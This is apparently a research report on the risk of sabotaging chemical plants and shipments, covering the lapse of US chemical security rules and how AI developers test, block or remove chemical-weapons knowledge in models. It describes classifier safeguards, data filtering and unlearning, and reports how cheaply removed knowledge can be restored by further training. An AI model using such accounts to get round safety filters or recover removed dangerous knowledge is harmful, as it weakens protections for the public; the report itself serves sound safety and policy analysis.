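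Even knowledge of chemical agents overlaps with process safety, since emergency planners also need to know how a toxic substance disperses. The sabotage argument is stronger as the narrower claim that an attacker who uses an existing store of chemicals does not need the skills to produce a weapon, which are only a small part of chemistry.

### What officials required of chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards offer some evidence of what American officials thought an attacker would need. A site that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it. The government then decided which sites were high-risk and sorted those into four tiers. The owner of a high-risk site assessed its vulnerabilities and wrote a security plan for the government to approve. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was supposed to inspect each of these sites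 every two years and could order an owner to correct failings.

The 18 performance standards that each of the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites had to meet set goals and left owners to choose the measures. They fall roughly into these groups:

- Four concern the perimeter, restricted areas, entry checks, and deterring, detecting and delaying an attack.
- Two concern people on the inside, through measures against insider sabotage and background checks.
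- Two concern the chemicals themselves, as the site ships, receives and stores them or as someone tries to steal them.
- One concerns sabotage by computer.
- The other nine cover monitoring, training, emergency response, changing threats, reporting and administration.

None of the 18 standards is meant to limit who understands chemistry or engineering. The standards are good evidence that officials thought access mattered, but much weaker evidence that they thought knowledge didn't, because they are addressed to plant owners. An owner can build a fence and check a visitor's identity, but can't control what people learn at university. Any set of rules for plant owners would therefore concentrate on access, whatever attackers most needed.

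### The lapse in July 2023

The programme (CFATS) expired on 28 July because Congress did not renew its authority in time. The House of Representatives passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill in the Senate.

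Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses, kept new firms out of the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies. There was some support for the claim of duplication. In 2021 the GAO had compared the standards with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some requirements that overlapped for certain facilities. The GAO also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some sites from the standards.

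Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* quotes Paul's prediction that "nobody will notice" when the standards end. CISA replied that it needed the standards to protect more than 3,000 facilities from terrorists. By November, CISA (2023) lamented that, for the first time in 15 years, the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security.

In June 2024, an amendment to the annual defence bill with 22 co-sponsors from both parties would have restored the programme, according to PCI Magazine's *ACD Urges U.S. House to Adopt CFATS Amendment as Part of NDAA* (2024). The attempt failed, and as of September 2026 Congress had not restored it.

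Neither side can show how the lapse has affected security. CISA told the GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects. The GAO wanted to examine the programme's old data on inspections and violations, but CISA no longer kept the data in a form the auditors could rely on. CISA had drafted an assessment of risks to the chemical sector in February 2025, but it was on hold while the administration reviewed its policies. CISA's last completed assessment dates from 2015.

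### The loss of terrorist vetting

CISA, an industry council, three trade associations and six chemical companies all told the GAO that the biggest problem since 2023 was the end of checks for terrorist ties. Companies can still check a job applicant's criminal record or credit history, but only the government can search its terrorist watchlist.

This agreement is informative, but the GAO cautions that its interviews don't represent the whole industry. The companies also had reason to name this gap rather than another. Vetting is the one measure they can't carry out themselves, so they aren't at fault for its absence, as they would be for poor fences.

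The vetting programme's record supports both sides. It checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. It cost about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match. The GAO treats the 13 matches as evidence of a substantial risk. But a watchlist match doesn't show that someone was planning an attack, and nobody has reported that any of the 13 were. The checks may also have discouraged people from applying, which the number of matches doesn't measure, but they would have missed any attacker the government didn't already suspect.

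The GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting to companies that want it, and ask Congress for the power to do so if necessary. The Department of Homeland Security refused, citing legal and privacy problems and the resources required. It said its existing voluntary help was enough and asked the GAO to treat the recommendation as carried out.

That voluntary help has shrunk as well. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 at the end of September 2024 to 52 a year later. The lower figure leaves out people who were on leave and due to quit by the end of 2025. The agency has stopped most of its on-site security assessments and cut its help with cyber incidents. Companies said they no longer knew whom to ask for advice. Much of the lost expertise was knowledge of particular sites, which replacement staff would take years to rebuild.

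### What the law keeps confidential

US law treats some information about chemical plants and shipments as too sensitive to publish. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), people could see a high-risk site's vulnerability assessment, security plan and inspection records only if they needed them for their work. Holders had to lock up paper copies, mark every page and destroy the documents once they no longer needed them. The public could not obtain the protected contents through freedom-of-information requests. The rules were still in the 2024 edition of the code, but they belonged to the programme that had lapsed, so it is doubtful how far they still bind anyone.

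Other laws protect similar material. Schierow reported at the time that the 2002 act creating the Department of Homeland Security exempted information about vulnerabilities from federal, state and local disclosure laws if companies gave it to the department voluntarily. For transport, the government uses a category called sensitive security information, which began in aviation and now also covers security plans and vulnerability assessments for ports, ships and railways. As with information about chemical plants, people must show they need it before they can see it.

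Congress had to handle worst-case release data more openly, because it had ordered companies to prepare the data partly for the public. The count of 123 sites with more than a million people at risk comes from these analyses. The EPA planned to put them online, but security officials objected that a searchable national collection could help someone choose a target. A 1999 law, the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, led to a compromise. People can read the analyses in federal reading rooms and take notes, but they can't make copies, and they can look up only a limited number of sites each month. Residents can still learn about a nearby plant, but compiling a national list is slow.

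These precedents all apply to particular documents or collections of data. None restricts textbooks on process engineering or general accounts of how a railway or chemical plant works. They support treating facts about a specific site as sensitive, but not the whole subject.

They also coexist with laws passed after Bhopal that require companies to disclose chemical hazards. In the reading-room compromise, officials limited the form in which people could get the information because hiding it completely would have defeated the purpose of disclosing it.

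### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from a 2004 study by Ackerman and colleagues, but there is little of it. They wrote that the recorded attacks reveal little about the abilities an attacker would need. They also thought that a major accident doesn't necessarily take much technical expertise, which would suggest that access and intent matter more than knowledge.

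That view is weaker than it sounds, because the deadliest incidents in their catalogue, Bhopal and the Channelview explosion, are best counted as accidents. They show that disasters can happen without any expert intending them. But a saboteur would have to cause one on purpose rather than wait for the right conditions to arise, and that could take more knowledge than the accidents suggest.

Other parts of the same study suggest that access matters. Ackerman and colleagues thought that inside help might well improve attackers' chances of success. They also argued that basic perimeter security should be the first priority if past attacks are a guide to future ones.

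The 1993 World Trade Center bombing shows why it is hard to separate access from knowledge. Schierow describes one of the bombers, Nidal Ayyad, a chemical engineer who used his employer's name to order ingredients for the bomb. Some suppliers refused orders that didn't come through official channels. Ayyad's training and his employer's good name both helped the plot, and we can't tell which it could have done without. The plotters made the explosives themselves, so the case bears only indirectly on releases from a plant.

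Around the end of the decade, American police stopped two attempts to release chemicals from industrial sites. The Justice Department, quoted by Ackerman and colleagues, saw them as a possible sign that such crimes were becoming more common. The cases are evidence that a few people wanted to attack chemical sites. Because the police intervened, the cases don't show whether those people knew enough to succeed.

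A simple formula shows what is at stake:

capable attackers = people who want to attack × share who can get access × share of those who know enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to cause a release and five of them can get access to a suitable store. If four of those five already knew enough, a chatbot that taught all 100 whatever they didn't know would raise the number of capable attackers from four to five. If only one of the five knew enough, the same chatbot would raise the number from one to five. The harm that added knowledge could do depends on how many people have access and intent but don't know enough, and nobody has measured that.

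This group may be small, since many people with access work in the industry and learn about it on the job. Better vetting would reduce the number of dangerous people with access, however much they knew. But the formula treats access as fixed, and knowledge could sometimes help an outsider gain access. In that case, teaching the other 95 people would matter too.

Computer skills may matter more than the other kinds of knowledge, because they could sometimes replace physical access and an AI model can supply them.

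## What chemical knowledge do AI developers now try to remove or block?

The chemical knowledge that AI developers publicly target is mostly about making, obtaining and using chemical weapons. If their rules cover a release from an industrial site, they usually do so under infrastructure or hacking. Some of the best-documented work measures or blocks dangerous chemical knowledge without removing it from the model.

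### A test of weapons chemistry

Developers need a test to find out what a model knows and check whether an attempt to remove knowledge has worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides one for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing should score about 25%.

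The test is a "proxy" because a public list of the most dangerous facts would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, resembles or forms part of the dangerous kind. Experts then removed any questions they considered sensitive. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

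An early version of WMDP-Chem had 412 questions, divided as follows:

| Category | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 130 | Basic science of the materials |
| Synthesis | 78 | Making the substance |
| Sourcing | 41 | Getting the ingredients |
| Purification | 20 | Cleaning up the product |
| Analysis | 21 | Checking that the product is right |
| Deployment | 65 | Using the weapon |
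| Avoiding detection | 15 | Hiding the work from the authorities |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | Related chemicals, responses to an attack and other topics |

Six of the eight categories, with 58% of the questions, cover the stages of a weapon from its ingredients to its use. They reflect the attacker Li and colleagues had in mind, who makes a chemical weapon or explosive in secret, outside a regulated laboratory, and then has to move it to the target. A saboteur who releases a chemical from an industrial tank skips most of those stages. The benchmark covers transport only of the attacker's own weapon, not of industrial chemicals by train or lorry. None of the categories covers how companies build, run or guard plants.

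The benchmark does cover attacks on infrastructure, but under cybersecurity. In a diagram of hazards, Li and colleagues give attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, as the kind of danger that the cybersecurity questions are a proxy for.

Li and colleagues built the benchmark partly to guide unlearning, but they didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Unlearning the other two subjects didn't remove the chemistry knowledge either. In the larger of their two models, the biology score fell from 76% to 31%, close to guessing, while the chemistry score fell only from 54% to 50%.

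Developers were still testing models on WMDP-Chem in 2026. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71%, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 64.6% for a coding model and 76.5% for the best of three competing models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 62.4% for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and 78.2% for GLM-5.3, the top scorer in its comparison. GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 59.7%. The question sets and methods differ slightly, but models that anyone can now download seem to contain considerably more of this chemical knowledge than GPT-4 did.

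Developers use these scores to help decide whether to release a model. Amazon used the test, along with studies of how much a model helps people, to judge whether Nova crossed its threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Reflection rated Beam's chemical weapons risk "Limited", partly because its score was similar to those of other open-weight models. WMDP-Chem doesn't test knowledge of chemical plants, so neither conclusion depends on what the models know about them.

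There is little public evidence even on chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evaluators have focused less on chemical risks than on biological ones, and some developers withhold results because they are sensitive.

### Anthropic's example rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed description of what it tries to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate AI models that check users' questions and a chatbot's answers, and stop the conversation if they detect dangerous content. This safeguard works while the chatbot is in use and does not remove the knowledge from the chatbot itself.

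The method starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is harmful or harmless. A language model writes many example conversations for each rule, and the classifiers learn from these to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. The developer can change what is blocked by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifiers.

The example rules for chemical weapons define three kinds of harmful content:

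- Conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, such as sarin.
- Ways around export controls, supplier checks and similar barriers for chemicals on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, the next list down.
- Data on how to get into chemical laboratories, and on when and where chemical research is taking place.

The third kind is knowledge about facilities, so the rules cover more than recipes. But it concerns laboratories, where an attacker might obtain chemicals or equipment, rather than plants that store chemicals in bulk. The first two rules don't cover chlorine because it is on neither schedule.

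The harmless list has three parts. The first covers ordinary chemistry, including common industrial processes, water purification and the safe handling of everyday chemicals. The second covers everyday requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as gardening advice. The third covers activities that are plainly harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons. It includes "sabotaging critical infrastructure", along with hacking into a power grid, planning an assassination and running a Ponzi scheme.

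The list marks where a specialised classifier's subject ends, and doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks sabotage is harmless. Sharma and colleagues point out that the classifier isn't meant to catch someone planning a bank robbery either. In their experiments, training on the harmless rules made the classifiers more than 40% better at resisting attempts to get round them, and leaving out any one of the three parts made them worse. A request for help with sabotage would still have to get past the chatbot's own training to refuse.

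The published rules therefore don't settle how the classifier would treat a plan to release chlorine from a plant. The attacker would be using a chemical weapon under the Convention's general purpose criterion, but chlorine isn't on the harmful list in the example rules, and the act resembles one that the classifier learns to ignore. The classifier that checks users' questions has broader instructions, which cover information that could help cause "widespread harm via chemical weapons". That might well include a deliberate release of chlorine.

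They also come from a research paper and don't describe everything Anthropic does. Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security reasons, and an earlier prototype used different rules. The classifiers that guard Claude today may cover much more.

### Chemical weapon, infrastructure or cyberattack?

Companies set out their policies in two kinds of document. A safety framework describes abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each ability would require. A usage policy lists what customers may not do.

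Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the version that took effect in July. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's.

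A release from an industrial plant does not clearly fit the lower threshold. Someone who causes one deploys a poison without creating it, and perhaps without obtaining it in the usual sense. The release may also be too small to qualify. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people but was neither of these. The framework's threshold that mentions sabotage concerns AI systems that undermine human control, not people who attack chemical plants.

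OpenAI tracks three areas of severe risk: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the lower of the two biological and chemical thresholds covers novices who use a model to create a threat. That wording again fits someone who makes a weapon better than someone who releases a chemical that already exists.

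A digital attack on a plant fits more easily into OpenAI's cybersecurity category. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Because this definition is based on how an attack is carried out, it could cover an attack on a chemical plant's computers whether or not any gas escapes.

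Reflection's cyber category explicitly includes a severe attack on critical infrastructure that kills or injures people. According to the company's description of its training data, it left out operational hacking material, such as malware code and collections of software exploits. It filtered the rest of the text for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and it plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm. It mentions no filter for chemical weapons or chemical plants.

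The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory makes the same division as the American companies. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests models for hazardous chemical knowledge under biological and chemical risks, and assesses cyberattacks separately.

The measure that most clearly covers a physical attack on a plant is a usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its products to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure. The April 2026 wording, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), gives power grids, water treatment facilities, medical devices, telecommunication networks and air traffic control as examples. Chemical plants aren't among them, but the list is open-ended and the US government counts the chemical industry as critical infrastructure, so the clause very probably applies. A separate clause on weapons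 covers making chemical weapons or their ingredients, designing ways to deliver them, and evading controls on them.

That wording may already be out of date. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) reports that a revision with new provisions on weapons development took effect on 12 November. A usage policy bans activities but doesn't remove knowledge from a model or specify which questions the model will refuse. Its effect depends on how the company detects and responds to violations.

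Which rules apply therefore depends largely on how a plant is attacked. Hacking it comes under cyber thresholds. Attacking it physically comes under the ban on disrupting infrastructure, but no threshold in Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework clearly applies. Either attack could count as chemical warfare under the treaty, though the developers' chemical rules mostly don't describe such attacks.

### What the safeguards cover

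The table compares these safeguards with the five classes of knowledge and access that a saboteur might use, and includes agent knowledge for comparison. The last column is based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection, and the bans it lists are Anthropic's.

| Knowledge or access | WMDP-Chem | Example classifier rules | Frameworks and usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knowledge | Main subject | Harmful for Schedule 1 chemicals | Thresholds and bans for chemical weapons |
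| General chemistry | Only where it relates to weapons or explosives | Mostly harmless | No general limit |
| Process engineering and safety | No category | Harmless for common industrial processes | Ban on use against infrastructure |
| Facts about one site or shipment | No category | Harmful for some facts about laboratories | Ban on use against infrastructure |
| Physical access and trust | No category | Harmful for information on getting into laboratories | Ban on use against infrastructure |
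| Skill with computer systems | No category, but a separate cybersecurity test | Outside the classifier's subject | Cyber thresholds and bans on hacking |

The clearest gap is in process engineering and facts about industrial sites and shipments. The bans forbid people from misusing this knowledge, but neither WMDP-Chem nor the example rules are designed to detect it in a model or stop the model from sharing it. The gap in physical access matters less because a model could at most advise someone on how to gain that access.

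A company with an empty cell in a public table may still have protections it hasn't disclosed. Developers have good reason to keep some filters secret, because an attacker who knew exactly what a filter caught could work around it. But outsiders can't credit a company with protections they can't see. A company that had removed facility knowledge would also need a test other than WMDP-Chem to show that it had succeeded.

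### Why the targets are narrow

One likely reason is that the law already provides a list of chemicals. A developer can set a classifier to flag Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few peaceful uses. No comparable list could separate dangerous from innocent conversations about chlorine. The general purpose criterion depends on why someone has the chemical, which a classifier usually can't determine from a technical question.

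A narrow target also causes fewer false alarms. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers raised the share of ordinary Claude conversations refused by only 0.38 percentage points. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the chatbot itself had not refused. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a difficult chemistry exam, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. These classifiers were built to detect weapons chemistry, and if they also had to detect dangerous questions about ordinary chemical plants, they would probably wrongly block questions from many more engineers, firefighters and students.

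This is made worse by how far innocent users outnumber malicious ones. Suppose people have a million conversations a month with a chatbot about running chemical plants, and ten of these involve a would-be saboteur (both numbers are invented). A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of the innocent conversations would stop about 10,000 of them to catch at most ten saboteurs. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors on chemistry questions, so this objection may weaken as classifiers improve.

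Blocking answers also works best against long, difficult projects. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker must complete every step of a process:

chance of success = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with help from an unguarded chatbot. With the classifiers in place, they assume that the attacker gets full help 60% of the time and partial help the other 40%, and that partial help gives a 50% chance of success. The average chance of success is then 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the classifiers make success tens of thousands of times less likely. Over five steps, the chance only falls from 77% without the classifiers to 27% with them.

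These assumptions are illustrative, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the model as realistic. But the model suggests why developers would start with weapons production, which takes many steps. A release from a plant might take fewer, given Ackerman and colleagues' doubts about the expertise required, and the same classifier would then give much less protection against it.

Severity explains why developers give priority to biology, since safety frameworks are for the worst disasters and a pandemic could kill far more people than any chemical attack. But it doesn't explain why, within chemistry, developers worry more about nerve agents than about industrial releases. The release at Bhopal killed far more people than Aum Shinrikyo's sarin did. A developer could reply that Bhopal was an accident and that few people have tried to cause another, but that would justify the priority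 by likelihood rather than severity.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track suggest another possible reason for leaving out physical sabotage of chemical plants. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* says a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that it must meet all five criteria. Sabotage might fail on novelty, since people could attempt it long before chatbots existed, or on measurability, since the public tests don't cover it. If it fails on measurability, the lack of a test would be one reason for leaving the risk out, and developers would then have little reason to create one.

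### The criticism from security specialists

Hersman and Nelson argue that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, and they blame this partly on testing. Some companies, they write, publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical attacks or improvised explosives. A biological test can't show whether a model would help with those attacks, because the technical steps are different. They also warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be practising for a biological one, so companies that watch only for the worst weapons could miss an early warning.

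Their complaint about missing tests is partly out of date, or at least too broad, since Amazon and Reflection both published chemistry scores in 2026. But WMDP-Chem measures knowledge of weapons, and more tests like it would not cover knowledge of facilities or transport. The point about different technical steps applies here too, because sabotaging a plant differs from making sarin at least as much as making sarin differs from growing a virus. A good result on one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

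Hersman and Nelson also argue that companies can't correct the balance alone, because they lack the classified intelligence needed to judge which attacks terrorists and governments are considering. Governments know too little about what the models can do and can't see the suspicious behaviour that companies observe among their users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearance would examine both kinds of information together. For industrial chemicals, this could help establish whether would-be attackers are looking for knowledge of plants and shipments at all, which the public record doesn't settle.

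## Could facility and transport knowledge be removed from a model?

Developers could probably remove some knowledge of chemical plants and shipments from a model, since existing methods have worked on biology and medicine. But process engineering, the broadest part of that knowledge, is also what people use to prevent accidents, and a model with a search tool can look up much of the rest. A narrow set of documents about security weaknesses is a more promising candidate for removal.

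### Filtering whole documents

The simplest method is to leave unwanted documents out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They started from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had judged close to the dangerous subject. A language model picked out technical terms from these papers, which produced a list of 6,178. The filter then worked in two stages:

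1. A program searched every training document for the listed terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look and stayed in.
2. A small classifier read each remaining document and scored how closely it resembled the experts' papers. Documents above a set score came out.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents, about 35 million of 410 million. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full text and some on filtered text.

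The test questions came from the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues dropped about a third of them from the multiple-choice test because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. On the rest, the score fell from 43% without filtering to 35% with the strictest filter. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the answers, the score fell from 36% to 24%, roughly the score expected from guessing. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 45% to 43%. Building and running the two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

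These models were weak by current standards, and even the unfiltered one answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a specialised subject with little downside, but no one has shown the same for a large model.

### Filtering single words

Dropping a whole document from the training data discards harmless text if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, the most closely related field.

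They first labelled the medical tokens in a sample of text, using the internal activity of an existing model. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over all the training text. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the new model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

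With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Document filtering had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

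The filtered models still answered health questions, usually badly. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and others were fluent but completely false. Removing knowledge from a model therefore doesn't ensure that it will decline questions it can no longer answer correctly. That would matter a great deal if the person asking ran a chemical plant.

### Putting knowledge in removable parameters

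Filters depend on finding the unwanted text. A method called knowledge localisation is less affected by text that the search misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of the network's parameters for the unwanted subject before training began. Text labelled as belonging to that subject changed only the reserved parameters. For some of the text labelled as harmless, they switched those parameters off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. All other text trained the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

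Researchers used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model retained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text. The method needed 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

A separate experiment tested how well the method tolerates missing labels. The researchers trained a model on simple stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from about one million. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed those parameters. This could be useful for chemical plants, where relevant facts turn up in many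 kinds of document and a classifier would miss some. But it is much easier to tell Spanish from English than to tell a description of a security weakness from a maintenance note.

### Unlearning and suppression

To make a finished model unlearn a subject, the developer assembles a "forget set" of text about it and a "retain set" of other text. The developer then trains the model further to make it worse on the forget set, while trying to preserve its performance on the retain set.

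The results depend heavily on the method and the forget set, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found with the model Mistral 7B in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. All three attempts in this table aimed to remove dangerous biology. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Attempt | Dangerous biology | College biology | College medicine |
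|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Method called RMU, experts' forget set | 30.9 | 60.4 | 44.3 |
| Method called RR, experts' forget set | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| RR, forget set filtered automatically from general text | 37.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |

A good method with a carefully chosen forget set removed most of the dangerous knowledge from the model and little else, but a poor forget set removed college biology and medicine altogether while leaving more of the dangerous knowledge in place.

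Zhu and colleagues also showed that a language model given only the name of a subject can write the forget set, as a kind of textbook. A developer could do the same for chemical plant security in an afternoon. The textbook would probably consist mostly of general engineering, because that is what a model can write about at length, so unlearning it would remove the knowledge that safety staff need most.

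Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with something like unlearning during pretraining. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, up to a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a "suppression" step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took over 20 times as many training tokens as after filtering alone, but in their smallest it took only three times as many. Suppression also did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, though much less than to their knowledge of medicine.

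### How long removal lasts

People can sometimes restore knowledge that a developer has removed. All four experiments on pretraining measured how much further training this takes.

| Experiment | Knowledge removed | Largest model | Training text needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering withstood about 300 million tokens |
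| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much after strict token filtering as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens after localisation, 85–92 million after filtering, 13 million after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens after filtering with suppression, 0.10 million after filtering alone |

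Filtering lasted longer than unlearning wherever researchers compared the two directly. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Forgetting That Sticks* that routine compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, can accidentally bring back some of the unlearned knowledge.

The token counts can't be compared between experiments, because the models, subjects and definitions of success all differed. After filtering alone, Shilov and colleagues needed at least 850 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi did. The twentyfold gain from suppression therefore holds only as a ratio within one experiment. The amounts of text were also tiny, since even 2.09 million tokens was only 0.010% of the text used to train the model. Glarou and Jaggi reversed every method they tested.

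Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had the skill and a suitable set of documents could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. The documents may be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

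None of these experiments tested knowledge of chemical plants or shipments. The subjects they removed are taught at universities and have their own journals and vocabulary, which helps a classifier recognise them. Facts about plants and shipments are scattered through manuals, inspection records, planning applications and local news. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Some facility knowledge, such as an assessment of one site's weaknesses, fits that description, but process engineering doesn't.

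### A million harmless documents

When few documents contain the knowledge a developer wants to remove, even a very accurate filter can remove mostly documents that don't contain it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of a developer's 100 million training documents contain facility knowledge. The filter catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 990 documents that contain the knowledge and about a million that don't, so only about one in every thousand removed documents contains it.

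The developer can improve this by running a second, slower classifier on only the flagged documents. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of the targets that reach it and mistakes 1% of the harmless documents for targets.

| | Targets removed | Targets missed | Harmless documents removed | Share of removed documents that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 990 | 10 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
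| Two stages | about 940 | about 60 | about 10,000 | 9% |

The filter now removes only 0.01% of the developer's harmless text, a hundredth of what it removed before, but it misses 50 more targets. For most purposes this looks like an excellent trade-off.

The average error rate doesn't show which documents are lost. The second classifier receives only documents that resemble the targets, and detailed writing about chemical safety will be the hardest to distinguish from them. Suppose the collection includes 20,000 accident reports, training guides and emergency plans, and all of them reach the second stage. If the classifier wrongly removes 8,000 of these and 2,000 other harmless documents, its error rate is still 1%, but the model loses 40% of the safety writing.

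A general knowledge test would probably not reveal a loss of chemical safety knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, general knowledge scores barely changed after the strictest filter removed tens of millions of documents. A developer would have to test chemical safety knowledge separately, before and after filtering.

Real filters make both obvious and subtle mistakes. Even with its second stage, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a news story about oil prices and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19. O'Brien and colleagues think their false-positive rates were probably high, but they didn't measure them on the real training text because labelling enough of it would have been a huge job. In a smaller test set, 44% of the documents flagged by the keyword list were real targets. That figure can't be applied to chemical plants, because targets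 made up more than a third of the test set but only one document in 100,000 in the invented example.

The second stage did help in practice, cutting the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96% in the last phase of training, which used a richer mix of scientific text. With it, the filtered models did slightly better on general knowledge and slightly better or worse at forgetting, depending on the test. How many target documents to miss therefore depends partly on which mistakes matter more, and for chemical plants, losing a safety guide might matter more than missing a target document.

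### Entanglement with safety knowledge

Unlearning is difficult when harmful and useful knowledge overlap, a problem called entanglement. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so changes meant for one spread to the other. Experiments in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) support the idea that unlearning damages useful knowledge more when the overlap inside a model is greater. But the researchers could change the overlap only by training the model differently, which may have changed other things as well.

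A saboteur could learn something about chemical plants from the same accident reports, operator training and emergency plans that are written for the people who prevent gas leaks or respond to them.

Token filtering would often be little help with accident reports, because the dangerous part is the explanation of what went wrong, which is the reason for publishing the report. Sarin production is an easier case, because few honest readers need instructions for it and a filter can remove them while leaving most of chemistry intact.

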